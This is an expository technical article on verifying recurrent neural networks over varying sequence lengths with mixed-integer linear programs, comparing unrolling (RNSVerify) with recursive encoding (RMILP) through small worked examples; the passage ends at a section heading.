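# Verifying recurrent neural networks over variable numbers of time steps: unrolling and recursive encoding

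## Recurrent networks, sequence length and mixed-integer constraints

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use RNNs for speech recognition, translation and the control of machines from a stream of sensor readings. Formally verifying an RNN means proving that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a permitted range, not only for the inputs in a test set. A feed-forward network maps one input vector of fixed size to one output, so a claim about it needs only the input range and the output limits. An RNN takes one input vector per step, and its output at step 50 depends on all 50 vectors. A claim about an RNN must therefore also specify a number of steps, or a range of them, and this accounts for much of the effort of proving it.

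One way to prove such claims is to translate them into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be integers, here 0 or 1. The two main translations are unrolling, which rewrites the RNN as a feed-forward network for one particular length, and recursive encoding, which defines the states reachable at each step from the constraints already written for the previous step. Both start by encoding one unit at one step in the same way.

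### The network and a small example

The activation function throughout is the ReLU, max(0, a), which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With m inputs per step and n hidden units, the hidden state at step t is

h_t = ReLU(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t-1) + b)

Here x_t is the vector of m inputs at step t, W_x is an n × m matrix, W_h is an n × n matrix, b is a vector of n constants, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) give this definition in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. The weights are the same at every step, so only the input and the previous state change. The starting state h_0 is usually the zero vector, and the output comes from h_t, directly or through further layers.

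Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input and one hidden unit, every weight is 1, and there is no constant:

h_t = max(0, h_(t-1) + x_t), with h_0 = 0

The unit keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, its states are 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The last sum is −2, which the ReLU sets to 0.

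If every input lies in [−3, 3], the state cannot reach 16 within five steps. The previous state is never negative, so max(0, h_(t-1) + x_t) is at most h_(t-1) + max(0, x_t), which is at most h_(t-1) + 3. Each step therefore adds at most 3, and five steps from zero give h_5 ≤ 15. Five inputs of 3 give exactly 15, so this is the smallest possible upper bound.

The user usually gives the verifier the negation of the claim, in this case "some permitted inputs make the state at least 16 at some step up to 5", and the verifier searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample to the original claim. If no solution exists, the claim holds.

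### What "variable length" can mean

In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) describes an RNN as effectively an infinite family of loop-free networks, one for each sequence length. A proof may cover one network in the family, all networks up to some sequence length, or the whole family, and readers can easily mistake one kind of result for another.

In the weakest sense of verification over variable numbers of time steps, the user picks a sequence length T and gets a proof for that T only, so another T needs another proof. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) use "variable-length" in this sense in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*. They verify networks that estimate battery charge or the remaining life of a turbine engine. Their method accepts a time series of any length, whereas earlier work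 needed fixed windows, but each analysis covers only one given length.

A stronger claim covers every length up to a limit. Jacoby and colleagues include this limit in the verification question as T_max, a bound on the steps for which the property should hold. In the example, h_t ≤ 15 is true for every t from 1 to 5.

The strongest claim covers every length. Here h_t ≤ 15 is false, since six inputs of 3 give 18, while h_t ≥ 0 and h_t ≤ 3t hold for every t. Checking infinitely many lengths one at a time is impossible, so a proof needs another argument, typically an inductive invariant, which is a set that contains the starting states and that no step can leave.

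A proof for length 5 does not necessarily cover shorter lengths. It does for the claim h_t ≤ 15, but only because the example permits an input of −3, which leaves the zero state at zero. Adding two such inputs to the front of a three-step run gives a five-step run that ends in the same state, so every state reachable at step 3 is also reachable at step 5. If the permitted inputs are [1, 3] instead, this padding is not available. The state is then always at least 5 after five steps but can be 4 after four, so the claim "at least 5" holds at length 5 and fails at length 4.

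Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that verification over a bounded number of time steps is decidable for systems that linear constraints can describe, meaning that some algorithm always terminates with the right answer. They also prove that no algorithm can do this in general when the number of steps is unbounded.

### Open and closed loops

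The example is an open loop, in which the inputs come from outside and can be any sequence of numbers in [−3, 3]. When an RNN controls something, it forms a closed loop with its environment, because its output changes the environment, which then supplies the next input. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) describes the environment by a set of states and two functions. One determines what the network observes of the present state, and the other gives the next state from the present state and the network's action. Hosseini and Lomuscio also allow a non-deterministic environment, in which the same state and action may lead to several next states and a proof has to hold for all of them.

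The difference can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that an environment sets the one-unit network's next input to x_(t+1) = 3 − h_t. Then h_2 = max(0, h_1 + 3 − h_1) = 3 for any first input, and the state stays at 3 from then on. The open-loop limit of 3t still holds, but it grows with every step, so after a few steps it is too loose to be of much use.

Claims about closed loops usually concern the environment, since the network's hidden state is rarely of interest in itself. The basic form is "after k steps C holds", where C is a linear condition on the environment's state. Akintunde and colleagues give the example that a cart on a track is at most 10 units from the start after 5 steps. This claim covers only step 5, so the cart could be farther away at step 4. A second form, "D holds within k steps, and C holds until then", involves all the steps up to a limit. Hosseini and Lomuscio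 add "C always holds", which has no limit on the number of steps.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, trace the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers to the set of outputs they use. A complete verifier uses the exact set, while an incomplete one uses a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set lies within the limits, so does the exact set, and the property is proved. If it extends beyond them, the exact set may or may not, so the result is "unknown". The distinction is less sharp in practice because a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some properties undecided.

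Another advantage of the exact methods is that when a claim is false, they produce a run that violates it. Akintunde and colleagues trained an RNN to keep a pendulum upright and checked it with their tool RNSVerify. One claim was that after three steps the pendulum would be no more than π/70 radians (about 0.045) to the left of vertical. The tool returned a run that started upright and at rest. The network applied a force of −1 at every step, and the pendulum ended 0.046 radians to the left. An engineer can replay such a run and retrain the network.

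### One ReLU in linear constraints

A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, and one binary variable is enough to choose between them. Let a be the input to the ReLU and y its output, and suppose a is known to lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The big-M encoding uses a binary variable d and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ a
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ a − l(1 − d)

When d = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·d becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. The constraint y ≥ a then requires a ≤ 0, so d can be 0 only when the ReLU is off. The remaining constraint becomes 0 ≤ a − l, which is true because a is never below l.

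When d = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ a, which together with y ≥ a gives y = a. Since y ≥ 0, the input a is nonnegative, so the ReLU is on. The constraint y ≤ u also holds because a never exceeds u.

Every solution of the constraints is thus a true input–output pair of the ReLU. Conversely, every true pair satisfies the constraints for some d. If a is negative, d = 0 and y = 0 work; if a is positive, d = 1 and y = a work; and if a = 0, either value of d works. Gokavarapu (2025) proves both directions in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* and extends the result to whole networks, provided that the bounds are valid for every unit. If u is set to 2 for an input that can reach 3, the constraint y ≤ u·d excludes outputs that the network can produce, and the solver may report a proof of a false property. Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding exact but give the solver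 more work.

(A reader who goes to the paper by Hosseini and colleagues will find the encoding in a footnote with the equation y = δx, a product of two variables. A linear program cannot contain that product, and the two upper limits on y above do its job.)

The name comes from versions that use a single large constant M in place of −l and u. Tjeng and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown on a classifier of handwritten digits by setting M to the larger of −l and u. Mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds. Most of the added time was spent computing the bounds, but the time to solve the main problem also rose, from 0.08 seconds to 133 seconds.

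### Why binary variables set the price

The bounds often determine in advance whether a ReLU passes its input. If l is zero or more, it always does, so y = a. If u is zero or less, y = 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable and needs no binary variable. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input may fall on either side of zero, need one.

A solver typically begins by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly but which only approximates the original problem. For a single ReLU, eliminating d leaves the upper limit y ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), so (a, y) may lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), while the real ReLU occupies only two of the sides. If this looser problem has no solution, the claim is proved. If it has one, the solver picks some d, solves separately with d fixed at 0 and at 1, and repeats the process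 within each case. With k unstable ReLUs there are up to 2^k combinations. Good solvers rule out most of them without examining them individually, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, trained by different methods. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the network with an average of 121 possibly unstable ReLUs, and 136 seconds for the one with 546. The slower network also left more wrong labels to rule out, so instability doesn't fully explain the difference. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have more stable ReLUs, which made verification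 4 to 13 times as fast.

Hardware and solvers have improved since then, but the number of binary variables remains an obstacle. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, tried a full MILP encoding on a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, they proved 40% of the images robust, although attacks had left open the possibility that up to 90% were. Reducing the number of binary variables is still the stated aim of *SART* (2026). This is more pressing for an RNN than for a feed-forward network of the same width, because each further time step adds up to n unstable ReLUs.

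### The example as a mixed-integer program

For the one-unit network, write a_t for the sum that enters the ReLU at step t. The constraints for the first two steps are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted input | −3 ≤ x_1 ≤ 3 | −3 ≤ x_2 ≤ 3 |
| Sum | a_1 = x_1 | a_2 = h_1 + x_2 |
| Bounds on the sum | −3 ≤ a_1 ≤ 3 | −3 ≤ a_2 ≤ 6 |
| Lower limits on the state | h_1 ≥ 0, h_1 ≥ a_1 | h_2 ≥ 0, h_2 ≥ a_2 |
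| Upper limits on the state | h_1 ≤ 3·d_1, h_1 ≤ a_1 + 3(1 − d_1) | h_2 ≤ 6·d_2, h_2 ≤ a_2 + 3(1 − d_2) |
| Binary variable | d_1 is 0 or 1 | d_2 is 0 or 1 |

At step 2, h_1 lies in [0, 3] and x_2 in [−3, 3], so their sum a_2 lies in [−3, 6]. In general, if h_(t-1) lies in [0, 3(t − 1)], then a_t lies in [−3, 3t] and h_t in [0, 3t]. The lower bound on a_t stays at −3 because the ReLU sets negative values to zero before the next step, while the upper bound grows by 3 at each step. Zero is always strictly inside the interval, so the ReLU is unstable at every step and needs a binary variable each time. Five steps therefore need five binary variables, which have 32 possible combinations.

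To test whether the state can reach 16 at step 5, we add the constraint h_5 ≥ 16. This contradicts h_5 ≤ 15·d_5, so the solver doesn't need to search.

Claims that tie the output to particular inputs are harder. For example, the claim "h_5 reaches 7 only if at least one input was positive" is true, since inputs of zero or less keep the state at zero. But if the solver keeps the bounds above and lets each d vary between 0 and 1, the triangle at step 1 permits h_1 = 1.5 even when all inputs are zero. That error carries into the sum at step 2, where the triangle permits h_2 = 3, and in general the approximation permits h_t = 1.5t. At step 5 it allows a state of 7.5 when the real one is 0, so it cannot prove the claim, and the solver has to branch. This is a small example of the accumulation of errors over time, which Lin and Hong (2026) give as a central difficulty in verifying RNNs in *Robustness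 Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. In this case, recomputing the bounds can avoid the branching. The negated claim restricts every input to [−3, 0], and under that restriction no sum can be positive, so every ReLU is stable and all five binary variables disappear.

### What does not fit exactly

The analysis so far assumes that the network and the environment are piecewise linear, meaning they consist of finitely many linear pieces. Many environments are nonlinear in other ways. For example, a pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, so Akintunde and colleagues replaced the pendulum's equations with a ReLU network that approximates them. Hosseini and colleagues make a similar assumption and point out that piecewise-linear functions can approximate a nonlinear system as closely as desired. However, closer approximations generally need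 more pieces, and therefore more binary variables.

The guarantee then depends on how the approximation relates to the real system. If it is merely close, both "true" and "false" results apply only to the approximation. The pendulum run above crossed its limit by about a thousandth of a radian, and only a replay on the original equations can show whether the original pendulum would cross it too. If instead the approximation encloses the real system, with one piecewise-linear function never above the true one and another never below it, a proof also holds for the real system. A counterexample may not, because it may use behaviour between the two functions that the real system never shows. The method is then sound but no longer complete. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses this approach for nonlinear closed loops, with the same ReLU constraints for the network.

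The same limitation affects the network itself when its units are not ReLUs. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), two widely used kinds of RNN, control their memory with gates built from the smooth sigmoid and tanh functions. Lin and Hong reduce the error by splitting the range of a unit's input into parts. A ReLU can then be represented exactly on each part, but sigmoid and tanh only get tighter upper and lower linear bounds, so some error remains however fine the splitting.

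## Unrolling the network into a feed-forward one

The loop in an RNN is simpler than most loops in a computer program because the length of the input alone determines how many times it runs. A sequence of five elements takes five passes, and Albarghouthi notes that one can work this number out without running the network. This makes it possible to unroll the network, which means replacing the loop with all of its passes, written out in advance one after another.

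Training software also unrolls the network to compute gradients. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses unrolling to track how a disturbance in the input spreads over a finite number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues turned unrolling into a verification method in 2019, and in 2020 Jacoby and colleagues knew of no other general approach to verifying RNNs.

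### Joining copies by their hidden states

To unroll the one-unit network for five steps, make five copies of the unit. The first copy receives x_1 and outputs h_1 = max(0, x_1), since the starting state is zero. A connection of weight 1 takes h_1 to the second copy, which adds x_2 and outputs h_2, and so on up to h_5. Written as one expression, the first three copies compute

h_3 = max(0, max(0, max(0, x_1) + x_2) + x_3)

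The value that the RNN stored for its next pass now travels along an ordinary connection between two layers, so nothing in this expression refers to memory.

This chain does not quite meet Akintunde and colleagues' definition of a feed-forward network, in which all inputs enter at the bottom and each layer receives values only from the layer directly below. In the chain, x_2 enters at the second layer, x_3 at the third, and so on. To fit the definition, x_5 must be carried through four layers before the network uses it. Their paper gives two constructions, which differ in the form in which they carry the inputs.

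### Input on Start and Input on Demand

Input on Start multiplies every input vector by W_x in the first layer and carries the products upward until their step comes. Input on Demand carries the raw inputs upward and multiplies each one by W_x only at its own step. The paper illustrates both with a sequence of length 4, two inputs per step, three hidden units and one output. The layers then contain the following values:

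| Layer | Input on Start | Width | Input on Demand | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4 | 8 | x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4 | 8 |
| 1 | h_1, W_x x_2, W_x x_3, W_x x_4 | 12 | h_1, x_2, x_3, x_4 | 9 |
| 2 | h_2, W_x x_3, W_x x_4 | 9 | h_2, x_3, x_4 | 7 |
| 3 | h_3, W_x x_4 | 6 | h_3, x_4 | 5 |
| 4 | h_4 | 3 | h_4 | 3 |
| Output | result | 1 | result | 1 |

The weights of the two networks differ very little above the first layer. In layer 2, the block of rows that produces h_2 is [W_h, I, 0, 0] for Input on Start, where I is the identity matrix, because W_x x_2 has already been computed and only needs to be added. For Input on Demand, the same block is [W_h, W_x, 0, 0]. All the other rows copy values for later time steps to the next layer.

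A waiting input takes up n numbers under Input on Start and m numbers under Input on Demand, so Input on Demand gives the narrower network whenever there are fewer inputs than hidden units. The pendulum controller that Akintunde and colleagues tested has two inputs, the angle and the angular velocity, and 16 hidden units. Unrolled over 8 time steps, it has 128 nodes in its first layer under Input on Start and 30 under Input on Demand. A network that compresses many sensor readings into a smaller state would be narrower under Input on Start, but the paper's experiments don't include one.

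The waiting values have to pass through each layer unchanged, and here the printed definitions need a correction. They apply a ReLU to every node of every hidden layer, which would turn a negative waiting value into zero. Take the one-unit network with inputs 3 and −1. The RNN ends at 2. If a ReLU acts on the waiting −1, the second layer receives 3 + 0 and outputs 3. The nodes that hold waiting values must therefore be linear. For a verifier that accepts only ReLU nodes, one can carry a value v as the pair ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), whose difference is v. (Some block sizes in the printed matrices are also off by one. Taken literally, Input on Start leaves out the last input altogether. The widths in the table are the corrected ones.)

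### Why the unrolled network is equivalent

Akintunde and colleagues prove for each construction that the unrolled network and the RNN give the same output on every sequence of the chosen length. The proof is by induction on the layers. The first block of layer 1 is ReLU(W_x x_1), which is h_1 because h_0 is zero. Suppose the first block of layer t − 1 is h_(t-1). The same layer holds x_t, or its product with W_x, so layer t can compute ReLU(W_h h_(t-1) + W_x x_t), which is the definition of h_t. After T layers the first block is h_T, and the output layer computes the same output from it as the RNN does.

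Their definition of an RNN has no constants b, but adding b wherever a layer computes a state does not change the argument. A nonzero starting state only adds the term W_h h_0 to the first layer.

The equality holds exactly for all real inputs, not just those in the permitted range. Every copy has the same weights, but a verifier for feed-forward networks does not need this information. The main practical advantage of unrolling is that any verification method for feed-forward networks also works for RNNs run for a given number of time steps, and improvements to feed-forward verifiers carry over without further work. RNSVerify came about in this way. Imperial College London's software page lists it as an extension of NSVerify, an earlier tool for agents controlled by feed-forward networks. RNSVerify uses the commercial solver Gurobi for its mixed-integer programs, but Akintunde and colleagues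 see no reason why an SMT solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic, could not be used instead.

An incomplete verifier also works. The unrolling itself introduces no error, so anything the verifier proves about the unrolled network also holds for the RNN at that length.

### Adding the environment

For the closed loop, Akintunde and colleagues define the agent as a function that takes the whole list of observations so far and returns the next action. An unrolled network can compute this function only for lists of a fixed length, so RNSVerify uses a different unrolled network for each time step.

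Write s_t for the environment's state after t steps. To check "after k steps C holds", the algorithm starts with constraints that put s_0 in the set of permitted starting states. Then, for each t from 0 to k − 1, it adds three groups of constraints:

- the observation that the agent makes of s_t
- an unrolled network of length t + 1, which takes all the observations so far and outputs the action
- the environment's transition from s_t, under that action, to s_(t+1)

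Finally it adds the negation of C for the state s_k and asks the solver for a solution, which would be a run that violates the claim. (The printed algorithm uses an unrolling of length t at step t. By then the agent has made t + 1 observations, so the length has to be t + 1.)

The one-unit network shows what the program looks like. Take the earlier closed loop, in which the environment's state is the network's input and becomes 3 − h after an output of h, and let s_0 lie in [−3, 3]. The claim is that after two steps the state is at most 1. The constraints are:

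| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | x_1 = s_0 | x_2 = s_1 |
| Unrolled network | h_1 = max(0, x_1) | g_1 = max(0, x_1), h_2 = max(0, g_1 + x_2) |
| Transition | s_1 = 3 − h_1 | s_2 = 3 − h_2 |

Negating the claim adds the constraint s_2 > 1. Both h_1 and g_1 equal max(0, x_1), so h_2 = max(0, g_1 + 3 − h_1) = 3 and s_2 = 0. The constraints have no solution, so the algorithm returns "true".

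The condition C may be a single linear inequality or several joined by "or". Akintunde and colleagues exclude "and" because the algorithm works with the negation of C, and negating an "or" gives a list of inequalities that it can add to the program. This restriction matters little for claims about a single step, because one can verify "after k steps, C and D hold" by checking C and D separately.

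### Until within k steps

The second kind of claim is "D holds within k steps, and C holds until then". Different runs may reach D at different times, so the algorithm works forward through the steps instead of waiting until the last one, and keeps only the runs that have not yet reached D.

At each step, the algorithm adds the negation of D for the current state. If the constraints now have no solution, every run has reached D in time, and the answer is "true". Otherwise, the algorithm tests whether any remaining run violates C at this step. If one does, it has broken C before reaching D, so the answer is "false". If neither test gives an answer, the algorithm adds the next observation, unrolled network and transition, and repeats the tests. If any run still has not reached D after step k, the answer is also "false".

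In the same environment, the claim "the state is at most 0 within two steps, and at most 3 until then" is true. At step 0, the runs with 0 < s_0 ≤ 3 remain to be checked, and none of them exceeds 3. At step 1, their state is s_1 = 3 − s_0, which is 0 only if s_0 = 3, so all the others remain. At step 2, the state is 0 in every run, so none remains.

The example also shows a slip in the printed algorithm, which uses the same k-round loop for both kinds of claim. That loop is right for "after k steps", which needs k transitions, but "until within k steps" requires testing the k + 1 states from s_0 to s_k. With k rounds, the algorithm would test only s_0 and s_1 in this example and wrongly return "false".

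Hosseini and colleagues write the same kind of claim as a finite formula: D holds now, or C holds now and D after one step, or C holds now and after one step and D after two, and so on up to k. (C and D are swapped in the first of the two places where they print the formula.) Different runs may satisfy different parts of this formula, so testing each part separately for all runs is not enough. The step-by-step procedure avoids this problem because it removes each run as soon as it reaches D.

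### Sound and complete up to the bound

Akintunde and colleagues prove that, for both kinds of claim, the algorithm returns "true" exactly when the claim holds. This holds because each solution of the constraints describes a real run of the system, and each real run gives values that satisfy every constraint. A solution assigns a starting state, observations, actions and later states that satisfy the environment's rules and the network's equations. The proof relies on the unrolled network being equivalent to the recurrent one and on the big-M encoding being exact. If either were an overapproximation, the constraints could have a solution even when the claim is true.

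The procedure also always ends, because k steps produce finitely many constraints and binary variables. An unbounded claim such as "C always holds" has no last step, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover rounding. Solvers work to a numerical tolerance and don't accept strict inequalities, so a result very close to the limit should be checked separately.

In slides for a 2019 workshop, Akintunde and colleagues add that verifying such systems against bounded claims is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a violating run exists is therefore NP-complete, as it is for a single feed-forward network. Memory and a closed loop make the individual problems much larger, but bounded verification stays in the same complexity class.

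### Encoding the same states again

The variable g_1 in the example is the first hidden state encoded a second time. The unrolled network for the second action starts again from the first observation and cannot use the state computed for the first action. A third action would encode both the first and second states again. After five actions, the program contains 15 hidden-state vectors, although the run has only five.

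Besides adding variables, the repetition weakens the relaxed program that a solver tries first, because h_1 and g_1 need not be equal there. At x_1 = 0, each may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.5. With h_1 = 1.5 and g_1 = 0, the relaxed program allows x_2 = 1.5, h_2 = 1.5 and s_2 = 1.5, which violates the claim that s_2 is at most 1. The solver then has to branch or detect in preprocessing that the two variables are always equal. If the second action used h_1 itself, the sum would be h_1 + 3 − h_1 = 3, and the relaxed program would prove the claim at once.

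A closed loop does not require this duplication, which follows from treating the agent as a function of its whole history. *Closing the Loop* (2026) also unrolls a closed loop, producing a single graph with one subgraph per step. Each subgraph contains the controller and an enclosure of the environment's dynamics, and passes the environment's state to the next subgraph. The tool then applies bound propagation and branch-and-bound to the whole graph. One copy of the controller per step is enough because the controllers have no memory. For an RNN, the subgraphs would also have to pass on the hidden state.

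### One network for each length

The network in the table above accepts exactly eight numbers, so it cannot process a sequence of three or five vectors. Going from length 4 to length 5 adds a layer and widens each of the four existing hidden layers, by three nodes under Input on Start and by two under Input on Demand. The user therefore has to build a new network and run a new verification. Hosseini and Lomuscio call this a weakness of unrolling and say their recursive method can handle a varying number of time steps.

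Part of this restriction comes from the strict layered form. Jacoby and colleagues unroll the one-unit network as a plain chain with an output at each of its five copies. They check whether any of the five outputs reaches 16, so a single verification covers every length from 1 to 5. One could attach outputs to the inner layers of the Akintunde networks in the same way, since layer t already contains h_t.

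A network can also be reused for a shorter sequence by padding the sequence at the front, as with the inputs of −3 earlier. Padding with zeros works in any network without constants b, but generally fails in a network with them because the state after the first zero input is ReLU(b).

Neither device covers sequences longer than the length the user chose at the start, and choosing a greater length makes the network larger. Jacoby and colleagues point out that sequences in real applications can have hundreds of elements, and conclude that unrolling suits mainly small networks and short sequences. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, still attribute the poor scalability of unrolling to the rapid growth of the unrolled network. Later that year, Xie and Alanwar (2026) wrote in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*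 that most verifiers for recurrent and other sequence models handle inputs of a given length and need more computation as that length increases.

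## Defining each step's reachable states from the last

The recursive encoding applies the equation for a single time step repeatedly, each time to the variables that represent the previous hidden state, so it doesn't need an unrolled network. Hosseini and Lomuscio introduced it in a three-page extended abstract in 2023. Hosseini and colleagues presented a fuller version in 2025 and called it recursive MILP, or RMILP.

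Hosseini and Lomuscio claim three advantages for the method: it can verify agents with several recurrent layers, it can handle a varying number of time steps, and it uses fewer variables than unrolling. They do not present the support for several layers as an improvement on unrolling. Unrolling also supports them, since each unrolled copy can contain any number of layers, and Hosseini and colleagues later used it on a controller with two recurrent layers. The next section gives a count of the variables.

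### The set definition

Let C_t be the set of inputs permitted at step t, and I_0 the set of starting hidden states. The hidden states reachable at step t are then

I_t = { ReLU(W_x x + W_h h + b) : x in C_t, h in I_(t-1) }

I_t contains everything the layer can output from a permitted input at step t and a hidden state in I_(t-1). The set of permitted inputs may differ from step to step. It can be any set, not just a box, that finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" can describe.

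For the one-unit network with inputs in [−3, 3], I_t is the interval [0, 3t]. Each set follows from the one before it, without going back to the first input.

To check a claim about the output at step t, Hosseini and Lomuscio take an input from C_t and a hidden state from I_(t-1), pass them through the recurrent layer and the output layer, and test whether the result can leave the permitted output set. (The sentence that introduces this problem places the input in the output constraint. The formula below it correctly uses the input constraint.)

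### The procedure buildConstraints

The 2025 version treats the environment's state s and the hidden state h as a pair. A function e advances the pair by one time step: the agent observes s, its network computes an action and a new hidden state from that observation and h, and the environment moves to its next state. With several agents, h holds the hidden states of all of them. The pairs reachable after t steps are

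P_t = { e(s, h) : (s, h) in P_(t-1) }

where P_0 contains every permitted pair of starting states. A procedure named buildConstraints turns this definition into a mixed-integer program. It returns a list of variables and a list of constraints:

- At t = 0, it returns the variables s_0 and h_0, and constraints that put each of them in its set of starting states.
- At any later t, it calls itself for t − 1, keeps everything it gets back, and adds the variables s_t and h_t with the constraint (s_t, h_t) = e(s_(t-1), h_(t-1)).

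Writing out e in linear form also takes some auxiliary variables, including a binary variable for each unstable ReLU. (The equals sign is correct only for a deterministic environment. Otherwise e returns a set, and the new pair has to lie in that set.)

To check the claim "after k steps, c·s ≤ d", where c is a vector of constants and d is a number, the solver maximises c·s_k subject to the constraints from buildConstraints(k). The claim is true exactly when the maximum is at most d. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample that includes the states at all earlier steps.

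RNSVerify searches for any solution to the negated claim. Maximising instead avoids a strict inequality and also shows by how much the claim holds or fails. It usually takes longer, according to Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), whose method *OVERT* verifies controllers without memory in nonlinear environments. When they do maximise, they use the upper bound the solver has proved, not the best solution it has found, so that an unfinished or slightly inaccurate search cannot make the result too small.

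A single maximisation settles one inequality at one step. Hosseini and colleagues rewrite every longer bounded claim as a combination of such inequalities, but an "or" between two of them can't always be settled by checking each one separately. In the earlier closed loop, s_0 lies in [−3, 3] and the environment's next state is 3 − h. The claim "s_0 ≤ 1.5 or s_1 ≤ 1.5" is true, since a starting state above 1.5 leads to a next state below 1.5. But s_0 and s_1 each have a maximum of 3, so neither part is true of all runs. Because both variables belong to the same program, one can add both negations, s_0 > 1.5 and s_1 > 1.5, as constraints and find that no solution exists, which proves the claim.

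### Three steps of the example, then a fourth

The open-loop example has no environment, so the inputs x_t are free variables with limits of their own. As before, a_t is the sum that enters the ReLU and d_t its binary variable. For T = 3, the procedure calls itself down to t = 0 and then adds the following, from the top row to the bottom:

| t | New variables | New constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | h_0 | h_0 = 0 |
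| 1 | x_1, a_1, d_1, h_1 | −3 ≤ x_1 ≤ 3, a_1 = h_0 + x_1, h_1 ≥ 0, h_1 ≥ a_1, h_1 ≤ 3·d_1, h_1 ≤ a_1 + 3(1 − d_1) |
| 2 | x_2, a_2, d_2, h_2 | −3 ≤ x_2 ≤ 3, a_2 = h_1 + x_2, h_2 ≥ 0, h_2 ≥ a_2, h_2 ≤ 6·d_2, h_2 ≤ a_2 + 3(1 − d_2) |
| 3 | x_3, a_3, d_3, h_3 | −3 ≤ x_3 ≤ 3, a_3 = h_2 + x_3, h_3 ≥ 0, h_3 ≥ a_3, h_3 ≤ 9·d_3, h_3 ≤ a_3 + 3(1 − d_3) |

The solver then maximises h_3. The constraint h_3 ≤ 9·d_3 limits it to 9, and the inputs 3, 3, 3 reach that value. The claim "h_3 is at most 9" is therefore true, and the same inputs are a counterexample to the claim "h_3 is at most 8".

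For T = 4, the procedure adds one more row:

| t | New variables | New constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | x_4, a_4, d_4, h_4 | −3 ≤ x_4 ≤ 3, a_4 = h_3 + x_4, h_4 ≥ 0, h_4 ≥ a_4, h_4 ≤ 12·d_4, h_4 ≤ a_4 + 3(1 − d_4) |

The first four rows stay as they are. Only the objective changes, from h_3 to h_4, and the new maximum is 12.

The longer program keeps the shorter one's constraints, but its answer can differ, so the solver has to solve the larger problem. It can still reuse any bound it has already proved. For example, h_3 ≤ 9 remains valid at T = 4 because every run of four steps begins with a run of three.

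The method handles a varying number of time steps only in the sense that a user does not have to fix T before building the program and can test each step as it is added. Each answer still covers a finite number of steps. Sidrane and colleagues had already used such a loop in 2021 for controllers without memory. Their loop adds a step, tests the property there, and stops at the first violation or at a chosen limit.

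In this open-loop example, recursion has no advantage over the plain chain of copies that Jacoby and colleagues use, because encoding their chain with big-M constraints gives the same rows as above. In a closed loop, the recursive program is smaller than RNSVerify's because it encodes each hidden state once, while RNSVerify encodes it again for every later action.

### Constraints in place of a computed shape

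RMILP requires h_(t-1) to lie in the reachable set I_(t-1) by keeping the constraints of the earlier steps in the program. The set consists of all the values that h_(t-1) takes in solutions to those constraints, but RMILP never lists these values or computes the set's boundary. To study s_k, it keeps h_k in the program but leaves it out of the objective.

The reachable set is easy to describe explicitly for the one-unit network, where every I_t is an interval. In general, each of n units can be on or off at each of t steps, so the set can consist of up to 2^(nt) linear pieces. Verifiers that compute an explicit set therefore usually use a simpler shape that contains it, which may lose precision. Suppose two units receive the same input x from [−3, 3], and one outputs max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x). The two outputs are never both positive, so their sum is at most 3. The smallest box around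 the reachable pairs is [0, 3] × [0, 3], which also contains (3, 3), whose sum is 6. A step computed from the box can then produce states that no input sequence leads to.

Sidrane and colleagues call the explicit version "concrete" and the version that keeps the constraints "symbolic". Concrete sets are very fast to compute one step at a time, but the excess grows with each step. Symbolic sets are much tighter, and each further step adds about the same number of constraints, but the time to solve the program can rise quickly. Their tool can therefore alternate between the two, for example by computing a box from the full constraints at steps 5, 15 and 20 and starting afresh from each box.

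The same choice appears in *Polyhedral Enclosures*. The basic version finds the minimum and maximum of each state variable after one step and uses the resulting box as the starting set for the next. To reduce the excess, a second version adds a copy of the one-step program with renamed variables, and equations that set the copy's inputs equal to the original's outputs. Extending this to k steps gives the same pattern as buildConstraints, but for a controller without a hidden state.

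### When a separate set for each step is enough

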